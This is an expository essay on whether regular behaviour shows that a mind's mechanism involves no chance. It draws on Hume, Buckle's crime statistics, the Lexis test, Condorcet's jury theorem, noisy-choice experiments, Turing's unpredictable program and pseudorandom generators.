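# What regular behaviour can show about randomness in the mind

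## The inference and the terms it uses

People who study minds, animals or machines can usually observe behaviour far more easily than what produces it, so they infer the mechanism from the behaviour. The mechanism is the inner process that turns an input and an inner state into behaviour. One common inference is that regular behaviour comes from a mechanism with nothing random in it. An observer might draw this conclusion when a person gives the same answers week after week, or when a rat's turns in a maze follow a pattern. Whether the conclusion follows is a question for psychology and neuroscience, and also for the philosophy of probability, because "random" has more than one meaning and people can easily make the inference without noticing which one they are using.

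The computer scientist Hector Zenil drew a conclusion of this kind in 2017. He was a co-author of *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25* (Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues, 2017), a study of how well people of different ages make up random-looking sequences. In *Our Ability to Keep 'em Guessing Peaks around Age 25*, the journalist Jordana Cepelewicz (2017) quotes him as saying that the brain is "highly algorithmic" and "doesn't behave stochastically, or as a sort of coin-tossing mechanism". (A stochastic process runs according to probabilities.) The paper does not contain this claim. Its conclusions are about age and mental ability.

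Cepelewicz supports the remark by pointing out that people's ability changed with age, which she takes to imply that the brain is algorithmic in nature. This support is weak, because a random process can also change with age, as a die does when its corners wear down. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, and one of its steps may be to toss a coin, so "algorithmic" and "stochastic" are not opposites. Zenil's narrower point holds up better, which is that counts of repetitions and similar statistics miss patterns that people notice at once, such as the even numbers running through the telephone number 246-810-1214. But chance may or may not be at work in a mind that notices such patterns.

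### The argument in premises

Neither Zenil nor Cepelewicz spells out an argument from order to the absence of chance. To get there, one needs something like this:

1. A random mechanism would produce irregular behaviour.
2. This behaviour is regular.
3. So the mechanism behind it is not random.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. It has the same form as "if it had rained, the street would be wet; the street is dry; so it has not rained". Premise 2 can be checked by observation once people agree on what "regular" means. The dispute is over premise 1, the claim that random mechanisms produce irregular behaviour. This sounds like a truism, mostly because "regular" and "random" can each change meaning partway through.

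### Four senses of "regular"

Behaviour can be regular in the sense that it repeats, that someone can predict it, that a short description captures it, or that its parts occur with stable frequencies. The sequence 010101… is regular in all four senses, but some other sequences are regular in only some of them.

Suppose someone tosses a coin a thousand times, writes the results down as 0s and 1s, and then reads the list aloud over and over. The output repeats exactly every thousand digits. A listener still cannot predict the next digit during the first reading, and the list almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

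The philosopher Antony Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, gives an example of predictability without repetition. Two fair dice are rolled repeatedly, and each roll is recorded as 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. The record is nearly all 0s, so a gambler who always bets on 0 wins 35 times out of 36 on average. But the record never settles into a cycle, and no short formula gives the positions of the 1s. Shannon's entropy formula shows that such a record can be compressed to about 18% of its length at best, which still leaves about 660 binary digits for 3,600 rolls.

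Zenil gave an example of a brief description when he answered readers' questions in *PLOS Science Wednesday*, a 2017 session run by PLOSScienceWednesday and r/Science AMAs. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7... never repeat, so no number has a meaningful frequency, but a one-line rule (start at 1, keep adding 1) generates them all. That rule also makes the sequence predictable. A pseudorandom generator, by contrast, is a program that uses a fixed rule to compute disorderly-looking digits from a starting number. Its output also has a short description, but an observer who doesn't know the starting number may do no better than guess.

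This third sense can be defined exactly. The algorithmic complexity of a string (also called Kolmogorov complexity) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. A string is incompressible if no program shorter than the string prints it. Most strings are close to incompressible because orderly sequences are vastly outnumbered, a point Eagle traces back to Laplace. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can have a description more than ten digits shorter than the string itself.

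A run of fair coin tosses is usually regular only in frequency. The share of heads settles near one half, but the order of the tosses has no pattern and the next toss could land either way. It would be odd to count this kind of regularity as evidence against chance. Richard von Mises, who built a theory of probability on frequencies, held in effect that a process is chancy exactly when it would produce a disorderly sequence with stable frequencies.

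How close premise 1 comes to the truth depends on what "regular" means. If it means stable in frequency, the premise is false of every fair coin. If it means predictable, the double-six record is a counterexample. If it means that a sequence repeats exactly or has a short description, the premise is much closer to the truth, since a fair coin tossed many times hardly ever produces such a sequence. But the argument requires that this never happen.

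### Two senses of "random"

A fair coin is as likely to produce a hundred heads in a row as any particular jumble of a hundred heads and tails, with a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ for each. The hundred heads do not look random, but the coin is equally chancy in both cases. Eagle therefore distinguishes a random process, which involves genuine chance, from a random product, which is a disorderly series of outcomes regardless of how it came about. The philosopher Thomas Icard makes the same distinction, noting that a chance process may produce something orderly and that there may be ways other than chance to produce something disorderly.

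A mechanism is deterministic if its input and inner state, described at a chosen level of detail, fix its output, and random if they do not. An output sequence is random-looking if it passes statistical tests of randomness, whatever produced it.

Everyday speech often doesn't separate the two senses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* observes, people use "random" more or less interchangeably with "chancy". If "random" describes the output, premise 1 amounts to "disorderly behaviour is irregular", which is trivially true, and the conclusion can only be that the behaviour was not disorderly. If "random" describes the mechanism, the conclusion is interesting, but the premise needs a defence that nobody has given. The argument can seem persuasive to a reader who accepts the premise in the first sense and draws the conclusion in the second, but that inference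 is invalid because the meaning of "random" has changed.

*There's a reason your kids keep you guessing* (Foley, 2017) did something similar within days of Zenil's remark, quoting it and glossing "stochastically" as "unpredictably". The two words differ in meaning. A coin weighted to land heads 99 times in 100 is stochastic but very easy to predict. A pseudorandom generator is deterministic, yet people can't predict its output without knowing its starting number. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) makes a respectable case for tying the word "random" to prediction. On that usage, however, whether a brain is random depends partly on who is trying to predict it and what they know, so the word no longer describes the mechanism alone.

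Behaviour can be random in the mechanism sense and still look regular. Eagle considers someone who catches a ball reliably but with some genuine chance of dropping it. An onlooker would see very regular behaviour, even though the throw and the catcher's state do not fix the result. Chancy outcomes can also depend on one another. Tomorrow's weather may be a matter of chance and still tend to resemble today's, so a person who bets on sun after every sunny day will make money overall.

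### Random at which level?

The definitions above have to mention a level of detail because whether a result is open or fixed can depend on how the event is described. The description "someone tossed a coin" leaves the result open, but the exact speed, spin and height of the coin may well fix it.

Nerve cells are a more surprising case, because the answer changes more than once as we look at smaller parts of the system. In *Indeterminacy in Brain and Behavior*, the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher (2004) reviews recordings from the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. When experimenters repeatedly showed a cat the same moving bar, a cell kept a steady average firing rate, but the exact pattern of its electrical pulses varied in a way that looked almost completely unpredictable, so the cell looks random given only the picture. In another experiment, researchers recorded the voltage across a single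 cell's membrane, cut the cell off from its neighbours, and injected the same voltage pattern again. The pulses came at the same moments both times, so the cell is deterministic given the voltage. That voltage depends on synapses, the junctions where one cell passes chemical signals to the next, and a pulse arriving at a synapse may have as little as a 20% chance of releasing a packet of transmitter.

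It is therefore a bad question to ask whether the cell is "really" random without specifying a level. Likewise, a claim that a person's choices are not random is incomplete until we specify what the choices are supposed to follow from, which could be the question put to her, the question together with her memories and mood, or the state of every synapse.

In the PLOS Science Wednesday session, Zenil said he thinks science gives more reason to believe the universe is deterministic than not. He may be right, but physical determinism cannot be what makes the brain unlike a coin-tossing mechanism, since in a deterministic universe coin tosses are deterministic too. His contrast between the two makes sense only at a level of description where coin tosses count as random.

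Indeterminism in physics would not settle the question the other way either. A cortical cell receives about 10,000 synapses, and Glimcher leaves open whether chance events at these synapses affect behaviour or get lost before they reach it. He also points out that a process that is determinate one level down could produce behaviour that looks random, as a computer does when it generates random numbers. The useful question is whether a system's input and inner state determine what it does, at the level at which a psychologist or an engineer describes it.

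### Four cases

With the terms separated, regular and irregular behaviour can each be paired with either kind of mechanism. Every pairing has a familiar example.

| Behaviour | Mechanism | Example | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (predictable) | Deterministic | A thermostat | Below the set temperature the heating goes on, above it the heating goes off |
| Regular (predictable, repeats when the input repeats) | Random | A sorting program that picks its pivots by chance | Every run takes its own route and ends in the same sorted list |
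| Irregular (no pattern in the order) | Random | Dice | The next throw is open, though each face keeps a stable frequency |
| Irregular (unpredictable without the starting number) | Deterministic | A pseudorandom generator | A rule and a starting number fix every digit, and the digits look random |

Premise 1 implies that nothing like the sorting program exists. The program picks one item from a list, called the pivot, by chance. Assume that it draws on a physical source of chance and not a pseudorandom one. It moves everything smaller in front of the pivot and everything larger behind it, then does the same with each of the two parts until there is nothing left to sort. If it sorts the names of a school class a hundred times, it almost never takes the same steps twice, but it returns the same alphabetical list every time, so the result shows no trace of the chance involved in producing it.

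The program is deterministic at the level of whole lists, since the list that goes in fixes the list that comes out, but its individual steps are not deterministic. A psychologist who asks how a person arrived at an answer usually wants to know about the steps. Readers who find this example too clever can consider the double-six record instead, where chance shows in the output but the output is still highly predictable.

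### Underdetermination and a weaker argument

An observer who sees only the sorted lists cannot tell whether the program picks its pivots by chance or always takes, say, the first item. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible accounts of what produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the idea with a shopping bill. A shopper spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She cannot have bought six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and the total does not show which. Such evidence is still useful because it rules out some accounts, even though it leaves more than one possible.

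Underdetermination can also be temporary. A receipt that listed the items would settle the shopping case. With the sorting programs, the observer could time repeated runs on the same list, because the number of comparisons varies if the program picks pivots at random but not if it always picks the first item. In other cases, two mechanisms give the same probabilities to every output an observer could ever record, including timings, so the observer cannot tell them apart by collecting more output of the same kind.

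Most scientists who argue from order to mechanism would probably make a weaker claim than the strict argument, namely that regularity makes a deterministic mechanism more probable. Gauvrit and colleagues describe their own measure in roughly these terms, saying that a string's algorithmic complexity measures how likely it is that the string was produced by a program "rather than by chance". The counterexamples don't refute this weaker claim, since it allows that random mechanisms sometimes produce order. It holds whenever the regularity is more likely under the deterministic mechanisms being considered than under the random ones.

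How strongly regular behaviour counts against randomness depends on which random mechanism is being considered. A hundred heads in a row are strong evidence against a fair coin but weak evidence against one heavily weighted towards heads. A sorted list is no evidence against a sorting program that picks its pivots at random, because that program and one that picks them by a fixed rule were both certain to return it. The phrase "by a program rather than by chance" leaves out programs that use chance, which are the case at issue.

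*A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* reports that complexity measures of the kind Gauvrit and colleagues proposed for short strings gave higher scores to human-made sequences than to randomly generated ones, apparently because the measures work on such short blocks. Treating those scores as evidence about mechanisms would therefore lead to the false conclusion that people are more random than a random process.

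## How random mechanisms produce regular behaviour

Chance produces order in several ordinary ways, as well as in unusual cases like the sorting program. The ordinary cases matter because premise 1, the claim that a random mechanism would produce irregular behaviour, may still be good enough to reason with if it has only a few odd exceptions. The simplest ordinary case is that independent chance events add up to steady totals. People who argued from regular conduct to the absence of chance long overlooked this.

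### Steady totals

In *Of Liberty and Necessity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued from the uniformity of human actions that they are as necessary as the motions of bodies. He thought we get the idea of necessity from nature, where all we find is that similar events regularly follow similar events and that we learn to infer one from the other. He argued that human conduct has both features, since the same motives always produce the same actions and we rely on this as confidently as we rely on physics. A prisoner planning his escape would rather work on the stone and iron of his cell than on the gaoler, whose nature he knows to be inflexible. A man who leaves a purse full of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon does not expect to find it there an hour later.

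How much this shows about the mechanism depends on what "necessity" means. In a note, Hume locates necessity in the mind of whoever considers the action and infers that action from what came before, not in the agent. Necessity of that kind is close to predictability, and chance outcomes can be highly predictable. Someone who always guesses that two fair dice won't land double six will be right about 35 times in 36. Hume would have asked for more than that, because he wrote "always". But nobody has observed human conduct without exceptions, and Hume knew this. He explains an obliging person's peevish answer by a toothache or a missed dinner. In another of his examples, a peasant can only say that a stopped clock often goes wrong, but a clockmaker finds a grain of dust. Hume drew from such cases the maxim that hidden, opposing causes lie behind every apparent irregularity, and he called chance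 "a mere negative word".

Hidden causes often explain irregular behaviour, and Hume was right that an irregular act does not prove chance. But someone who follows his maxim will count regular conduct as evidence of necessity and attribute irregular conduct to undiscovered causes. No conduct could then count against necessity, so the observed uniformity supports it much less than Hume suggests.

In the nineteenth century governments began to publish yearly tables of crimes and deaths, which supplied statistics for the argument. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet reported in 1835 that nearly the same number of murders took place every year, and that murderers even used the various weapons in the same proportions. The historian Henry Thomas Buckle quoted him in *History of Civilization in England* and used such figures to argue against free will. Buckle regarded free will as the old doctrine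 of chance carried over into the study of the mind, so his argument is a version of the one at issue here. He came close to stating premise 1 when he wrote that, if no regularity turned up in the moral conduct of a society, we might believe that people's actions depend on "some capricious and personal principle peculiar to each man", such as free will.

Buckle thought suicide was the most striking test because it seems to depend completely on the individual. He gave the yearly number of suicides in London from 1846 to 1850 as 266, 256, 247, 213 and 229. He thought this regularity was "greater than could be expected by the most sanguine believer in social laws", and concluded that in a given state of society a certain number of people must end their own lives.

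Around 1860, Robert Campbell replied in *On a Test for Ascertaining whether an Observed Degree of Uniformity* that Buckle had drawn moral conclusions from the uniformity without first asking whether it was greater than one would expect if such events happened to individuals purely by chance.

If each person in a city of a million independently has a 4 in 10,000 chance of doing some particular thing in a given year, the expected number of cases is 400. For rare independent events, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is almost equal to the expected number, so the standard deviation, its square root, is about 20. The count will fall between 380 and 420 in roughly two years out of three, and outside 360 to 440 in only about one year in twenty. Someone who read counts of 391, 412, 405 and 388 in successive yearbooks might well suspect that a law governed them, although by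 assumption only chance decides who acts.

Larger totals also vary less relative to their size. The typical deviation is 5% of the total when the expected number is 400, but 0.5% when it is 40,000. A country can therefore have extremely regular totals even if each inhabitant is as unpredictable as before.

Buckle's London figures average about 242, so independent chance would give them a standard deviation of about 16. Their actual standard deviation is about 21, so the figures he found astonishingly regular are, if anything, slightly less regular than chance alone would have made them. He also reported that the number of people accused of crimes in France fluctuated less from year to year than the number of men who died in Paris. But deaths may themselves fluctuate more than independent chance would make them, so this comparison doesn't show that crime was more regular than chance.

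In the 1870s the German statistician Wilhelm Lexis developed a general test for this question. Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz explained it in a 1904 paper, translated by Sheynin in *Studies in the History of Statistics and Probability* (2018). The test compares how much a series of yearly figures actually varies with how much it would vary if every case were an independent draw with the same fixed probability, like a ball drawn from an urn and then put back. Klaus-Peter Heiss's encyclopedia entry *Lexis, Wilhelm* describes the ratio of these two variances, called the Lexis quotient.

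A quotient near 1 means that the series is about as steady as independent chance would make it. A quotient well above 1 means that it is less steady, usually because the underlying probability changed from year to year. A quotient well below 1 means that it is steadier than independent chance allows, so the cases must be linked in a way that makes an excess in one place offset a shortfall in another. For Buckle's five years the quotient is about 1.9. By a formula that Heiss reports, chance alone typically moves the quotient of a five-year series about 0.7 away from 1, so 1.9 is not remarkable, and it gives no sign that the series is steadier than chance could make it.

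Lexis tried the test on the ratio of boys to girls at birth, using two years of monthly figures from 34 Prussian districts. The 816 ratios varied about as much as if the babies had been drawn at random from an urn with 1,063 boys for every 1,000 girls. This was one of the steadiest series he found. Most figures about populations and their moral conduct varied more than independent chance would predict, so Lexis thought people had been too impressed by their constancy. According to Bortkiewicz, nobody had found such a series that was steadier than chance unless something visibly regulated it.

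He also explained why large series usually don't look like pure chance. Variation from chance in the individual cases shrinks relative to the total as the number of cases grows, but variation from changes in the underlying probability does not. Suppose the probability varies by about 5% from year to year. With 40 expected cases, this raises the standard deviation only from 6.3 to 6.6, too small a change to notice. With 40,000 expected cases, it raises it from 200 to about 2,000. A small series can therefore look as if its probability is fixed even when it is changing.

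Regular totals are evidence against independent chance only if they are steadier than such chance would produce, and even then they rule out only the independence. An office that issues exactly 400 fishing licences every year has a Lexis quotient of 0, but it may choose the 400 applicants by lot. Nor does a quotient of 1 prove that chance is at work in anyone's mind. The totals would vary in the same way if each person's reasons completely determined what they did and were unrelated to anyone else's. As Campbell said, if the uniformity is no greater than chance would give, Buckle's argument becomes "a pure metaphysical question".

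### Many unreliable parts

Buckle added up the acts of many people, but similar arithmetic can apply within one person's brain, which has a great many parts that may each behave a little erratically. For example, if 101 units each signal whether a light is on or off, and each is right 60% of the time independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

This works because errors partly cancel. On average 60.6 of the 101 units are right, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. The group goes wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is about two standard deviations below the average. With 1,001 units, the average is 600.6 and the standard deviation about 15.5, so a wrong majority is more than six standard deviations below the average and happens less than once in ten billion decisions. The gap between the average and the halfway mark grows in proportion to the number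 of units, but the standard deviation grows only as the square root of that number, so a large enough group can come as close to perfect reliability as required. This result is called Condorcet's jury theorem, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who applied it to juries and voters.

The individual units are still as random as before. In every decision, about 400 of the 1,001 get the answer wrong, and it is a different 400 each time. An observer who records only the final answer sees predictable behaviour that repeats whenever the input repeats, while one who records a single unit finds it right only slightly more often than a coin toss would be.

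The units have to be at least roughly independent. Suppose that on one occasion in ten some shared disturbance, such as a flash of glare, lowers every unit's chance of being right from 60% to 40%. The majority is then nearly always wrong, and adding more units makes it even more likely to be wrong, so the group's overall accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Lexis met the same problem with his large populations, where chance in the separate cases averages out but a change that affects all of them does not.

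Glimcher left open whether chance events at synapses affect behaviour. Pooling could prevent them from doing so, depending on how independent the events are and whether the cells further along average them. The calculation can't settle either question, but it does show that a person could answer the same question the same way every time even if there were chance at every synapse.

### Noise with room to spare

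Chance can also leave behaviour regular when there is only one noisy quantity and nothing to average. Suppose a person compares two options, and her estimate of how much better A is than B consists of a true advantage, m, plus a random error with standard deviation s. She picks A whenever the total is above zero. The noise changes her choice only when the error is negative and larger than m. If the errors follow the normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the probability of this is

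Φ(−m/s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

When the advantage is four times the standard deviation of the noise (m/s = 4), the choice flips about 3 times in 100,000. When it is half the standard deviation, the choice flips 31% of the time. The mechanism and the noise can be the same in both cases. An observer would therefore think this person very erratic after watching only her close calls, and not random at all after watching her choose only between options that were far apart.

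The flip rate at wide margins depends heavily on the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, reviewed evidence that the noise in human judgement is often heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a bell curve. Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, gives a flip about 3 times in 1,000 at a margin of four standard deviations, a hundred times as often as the normal distribution. A person with such noise would still look very regular to someone who had seen only a few dozen of her choices.

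Choices between gambles show the pattern we would expect from a threshold. In a classic experiment that Sanborn and colleagues describe, people decided whether to play a game in which they had to roll dice to beat a given poker hand. Their decisions were inconsistent, and more so when playing and declining were closer in expected value (the average payoff over many plays). Across the literature, when people face the same two options of similar expected value a second time, they reverse their choice on about 25% of trials. Some of these reversals could come from learning or a gradual change of taste, which repeated-choice experiments have to separate from noise.

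People are far more consistent when one option dominates the other. Dominance here means that for any sum one cares to name, the better option offers at least as good a chance of winning that sum or more, and for some sums a better chance. Sanborn and colleagues give this example:

| | Chance of £30 | Chance of £10 | Otherwise | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 15% | 10% | nothing | £5.50 |
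| Option B | 10% | 15% | nothing | £4.50 |

Option A gives a better chance of £30 than option B and the same 25% chance of winning at least £10, so nobody who likes money has a reason to prefer B. In two studies of choices like this one, people were inconsistent only 2.39% of the time in one and 5.48% in the other.

These figures rule out the simplest account of the noise, that people know what they want but sometimes press the wrong key. Such slips should cause about as many reversals in one kind of choice as in the other. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the threshold model above. A and B differ by only £1 in expected value, so if noise only blurred the overall value of each option, people should be about as inconsistent over this pair as over other pairs that differ by £1. Sanborn and colleagues conclude that noise added at the response stage is not enough to explain the inconsistency.

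They discuss several solutions. The amount of noise might depend on which options a person is comparing, or people might first check whether one option dominates and weigh the options up only if neither does. The solution they find simplest puts the randomness in the person's preferences. She has no fixed utility function (the rule for how much each sum of money is worth to her). Each time she chooses, she draws a new one at random and picks the option it ranks higher.

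One can work out what this does to the example. Write u(30) and u(10) for the values she places on £30 and £10, and count nothing as 0. A is worth 0.15u(30) + 0.10u(10), and B is worth 0.10u(30) + 0.15u(10). The difference is

0.05 × [u(30) − u(10)],

which is positive for every utility function on which £30 is worth more than £10. So whichever function she draws, she chooses A. The draw is as random as ever, but all the possible draws agree.

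The value functions can rank £10 for certain and an even chance of £21 differently. If value rises in step with money, the gamble is worth 10.5 against 10, and she takes it. If value rises with the square root of money, the gamble is worth about 2.3 against 3.2, and she takes the sure £10. A person who draws one of these two functions at random each time will keep varying in this choice when it is repeated, but will always choose the same way between A and B. Such a model also needs an occasional slip to account for the 2.39% and 5.48%.

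A person who first checks for dominance by a fixed rule would choose A just as reliably, so choices with a dominated option can't show whether she draws utility functions at random or has a rule for spotting the better option. They do show that the same people can choose regularly in some cases and irregularly in others. It would be odd to conclude that a person's mind contains chance when she compares close options but not when she compares A with B.

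### Random searches that end in one answer

The sorting program in the table of four cases, which programmers call randomised quicksort, picks its pivots at random but always produces the same output from the same list. It stops only when every name is in its right place, and the names have only one alphabetical order if no two pupils share a name. A run of unlucky pivots makes the program take longer but doesn't change the result.

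Counting the program's steps reveals the delay. For a class of thirty, the program makes about 128 comparisons between names on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. If it always picked the remaining name that comes first or last in the final order, it would need 435. A version that always takes the first name on the list as its pivot makes all 435 comparisons when the list is already in order. Programmers use random pivots partly so that no particular list is bound to be slow. So chance can be a useful part of a mechanism whose job is to give one correct answer.

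A person could solve some problems in a similar way. Suppose someone has to make an English word out of the letters H, G, T, I and L, and tries them in random orders until she recognises a word. There are 120 orders, and only one of them, LIGHT, is an ordinary word. If she doesn't keep track of the orders she has tried, she will need 120 attempts on average, sometimes two or three and sometimes several hundred. But if she keeps going, she will always say "light". If a psychologist wrote down only her answers, the record would be perfectly regular, even though every step of her search was random.

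Real people probably don't solve anagrams quite so blindly, but the idea that minds search partly by chance is a serious one. Sanborn and colleagues propose that the brain approximates probabilistic reasoning by sampling, using randomness to move from one hypothesis to another. On their view, noise helps people explore alternatives and isn't simply a defect. Such a search often won't end in a single answer. But when the problem has one recognisable solution and the person has time to reach it, the randomness of the search doesn't show in her final answer.

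### What identical responses do show

Regular behaviour is still evidence for a deterministic mechanism, and one can calculate how strong it is. Suppose a person is asked the same question ten times and gives the same answer every time. A mechanism with a fixed answer to the question would certainly produce this result. A random mechanism that departs from its usual answer 30% of the time, independently each time, would give its usual answer ten times in a row with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.028, or about 35, so an observer who thought the two mechanisms equally probable beforehand should now favour the deterministic one by about 35 to 1.

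If the rival is instead a random mechanism that departs from its usual answer once in 1,000 times, it gives ten usual answers in a row with probability 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.01, so the observer has learned almost nothing about which mechanism is at work. She would need about 3,600 identical answers to favour the deterministic one by 35 to 1.

An observer with no particular rival in mind can instead ask how high the deviation rate could be. If the rate is q, the probability of a hundred responses with no deviation is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 3%. After a hundred responses with no deviation, she can therefore rule out rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. As a rule of thumb, n identical responses leave open a deviation rate of up to 3/n. Similarly, an engineer who has seen a machine give a thousand acceptable outputs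 can't exclude a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Both calculations treat each response as a fresh trial, which can overstate the evidence the responses provide. A person may remember her first answer and repeat it, in which case ten identical answers provide little more evidence than one. The noise may also persist. Sanborn and colleagues report that noise in human judgement has long-range autocorrelation, meaning that deviations at one moment resemble deviations much later. In the extreme case, a person might settle a question by tossing a mental coin once in the morning and sticking with the result all day. A hundred identical answers that day would not rule out a random mechanism that could produce a different answer the next day.

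Even with fresh trials, the 3% limits only how often the answer departs from the usual one, not how much chance goes into producing it. Each of the 101 units in the earlier example is wrong 40% of the time, yet the group deviates only about 2% of the time, a rate that a hundred identical responses can't rule out. With 1,001 units making one decision a second, the majority would be wrong about once in four hundred years. The observer could truthfully report a tiny deviation rate while hundreds of units went wrong every second.

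For a single noisy comparison, a hundred identical choices show that the margin between the options is probably at least about 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise. They don't measure the size of the noise, since doubling both the margin and the noise would leave the behaviour unchanged. An experimenter who wants to find the noise should therefore make the options nearly equal, because easy questions produce choices too consistent to reveal it.

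## When outputs cannot separate chance from a hidden rule

If an experimenter makes two options nearly equal, a person's choices between them will probably vary. Chance in the person's mind could cause this variation, but so could a fixed rule whose output has no visible pattern. An observer who finds no rule in a long record of choices may therefore be watching a random mechanism, or may have missed the rule.

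### A program that Turing defied anyone to predict

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing discussed an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells a person what to do in every situation. A driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones may have no rule for a faulty signal that shows both. Turing agreed that nobody could write a complete set of such rules, which he called rules of conduct. But a machine only has to obey what he called laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as they apply to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak".

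The argument would be valid if it instead started from the premise that people have no complete laws of behaviour, because Turing accepted that every machine obeys such laws. But he saw no way to establish that premise. We can only look for laws of behaviour by observing, and he knew of no circumstances in which we could say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

Turing argued that if people could always find laws of behaviour where they exist, they should be able to watch a computer and learn enough to predict it within a reasonable time, "say a thousand years". To challenge this, he described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number.

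At one reply every two seconds, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies in a thousand years. But there are 10¹⁶ possible sixteen-digit inputs, so she would have tried fewer than two in every million. Trying them all would take about 630 million years. If the program started afresh each time, it always gave the same reply to the same input, so an observer could see its regularity by repeating inputs, even though its replies to new ones looked random.

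Turing gave no details of the program, and his challenge doesn't prove that nobody could have met it. But cryptographers have since published many functions of this kind, and some have remained unpredictable despite decades of attempts by people who knew everything about them except a secret number. So someone who studies a person's choices for years and finds no law has learned something about how hard a law would be to find, but much less about whether one exists.

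### Swapping a rule for chance, and chance for a rule

In another part of the paper, Turing made a substitution in the opposite direction and used chance to imitate a machine that may have contained none. He was answering the objection that the nervous system is continuous. A small error about the size of one nerve impulse can make a large difference to the next, so a digital computer, which moves in jumps between definite states, supposedly could not mimic it. Turing replied with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, which calculated with smoothly varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what answer a given analyser would type, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, for instance, it could choose at random among five values near 3.14, with the probabilities in the second column here:

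| Answer | Probability | Two-digit numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 | 00 to 04 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 | 05 to 19 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 | 20 to 74 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 | 75 to 93 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 | 94 to 99 |

Turing thought an interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. This is right for a single answer, but repeated answers could reveal a difference. Two independent draws from the table agree about 37% of the time. If the analyser's errors drift slowly, so that an answer of 3.15 usually follows another 3.15, its successive answers will agree more often than that, and an interrogator who asks enough times will notice. The computer could match this pattern by making each draw depend on the one before. Two mechanisms are therefore observationally equivalent only if they give the same probability to every sequence of outputs, not just the same overall frequency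 to each output.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing considered a computer with a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He said that we can't normally tell by observing a machine whether it has a random element, because a machine that made its choices depend on the digits of π would produce a similar effect. The third column of the table gives an example. The digits of π after the decimal point, taken in pairs, begin 14, 15, 92, 65, 35, 89, 79, 32, 38, 46. A computer that used these pairs to select its answers would say 3.13, 3.13, 3.15, 3.14, 3.14, 3.15, 3.15, 3.14, 3.14, 3.14.

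Nobody has proved that the digits of π keep stable frequencies for ever, but every long stretch that people have examined looks like the output of a fair ten-sided die. An interrogator who didn't suspect that the digits came from π would have no reason to think that a fixed rule, rather than a die, had produced them.

### Short rules with disorderly outputs

A toy example shows how a pseudorandom generator works and how one can fail. Take a number x from 0 to 15, multiply it by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Record a 1 if x is at least 8 and a 0 if it is not. Starting from 0, x takes the values

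0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9,

and then returns to 0. The recorded digits are

0001000011101111,

after which they repeat.

The generator visits every number once per cycle, so it produces exactly as many 1s as 0s, and an observer who only counted digits would find nothing wrong. But if she always guessed that the next digit would match the last, she would be right ten times out of sixteen. She might also notice that the second eight digits are the first eight with 0s and 1s swapped, which would let her predict every digit after the eighth without knowing the rule. Someone who knows the rule needs at most five digits to work out the value of x. If the first four are 0001, for example, x began at 0 or 7, and the fifth digit shows which.

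Generators in practical use have more complicated rules and much longer starting numbers, called seeds. Software that picks a language model's next word usually relies on one. Cryptographers judge generators by the next-bit test, which Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali introduced in the early 1980s. The seed is drawn at random and kept secret, and an observer who knows the rule sees the first k binary digits of the output. The generator passes if, for every k, no efficient procedure can guess digit k + 1 with a probability noticeably above one half. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, and a margin is noticeable unless it shrinks faster than 1 divided by every such power.

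Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator that passes this test, which only concerns guessing the next digit, also passes every other efficient statistical test. Suppose a generator fails some efficient test, meaning that the test accepts m digits of its output and m coin tosses at rates that differ by d. If we replace the coin tosses with generator output one digit at a time, the acceptance rate changes by d in total, so at least one of the m replacements must change it by d/m or more. The acceptance rate then depends on whether the digit at that position came from the generator or from a coin, and we can use this difference to guess the digit correctly more than half the time. The generator therefore also fails the next-digit test.

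Nobody has proved that any particular generator passes every efficient test for randomness. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in computer science. People trust certain generators because many capable attackers have tried to predict them and failed. Turing thought this kind of evidence could never be conclusive.

Passing the test also doesn't make a generator observationally equivalent to a coin in the strict sense. With a seed of 128 binary digits, a generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different outputs, while a million coin tosses can come out in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways. An observer with unlimited time could run the rule from every seed and check whether any of them produces the record she has, but at a trillion seeds a second this would take about ten billion billion years. For an observer who can't do that, the generator is as good as a coin, but only because the search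 would take too long.

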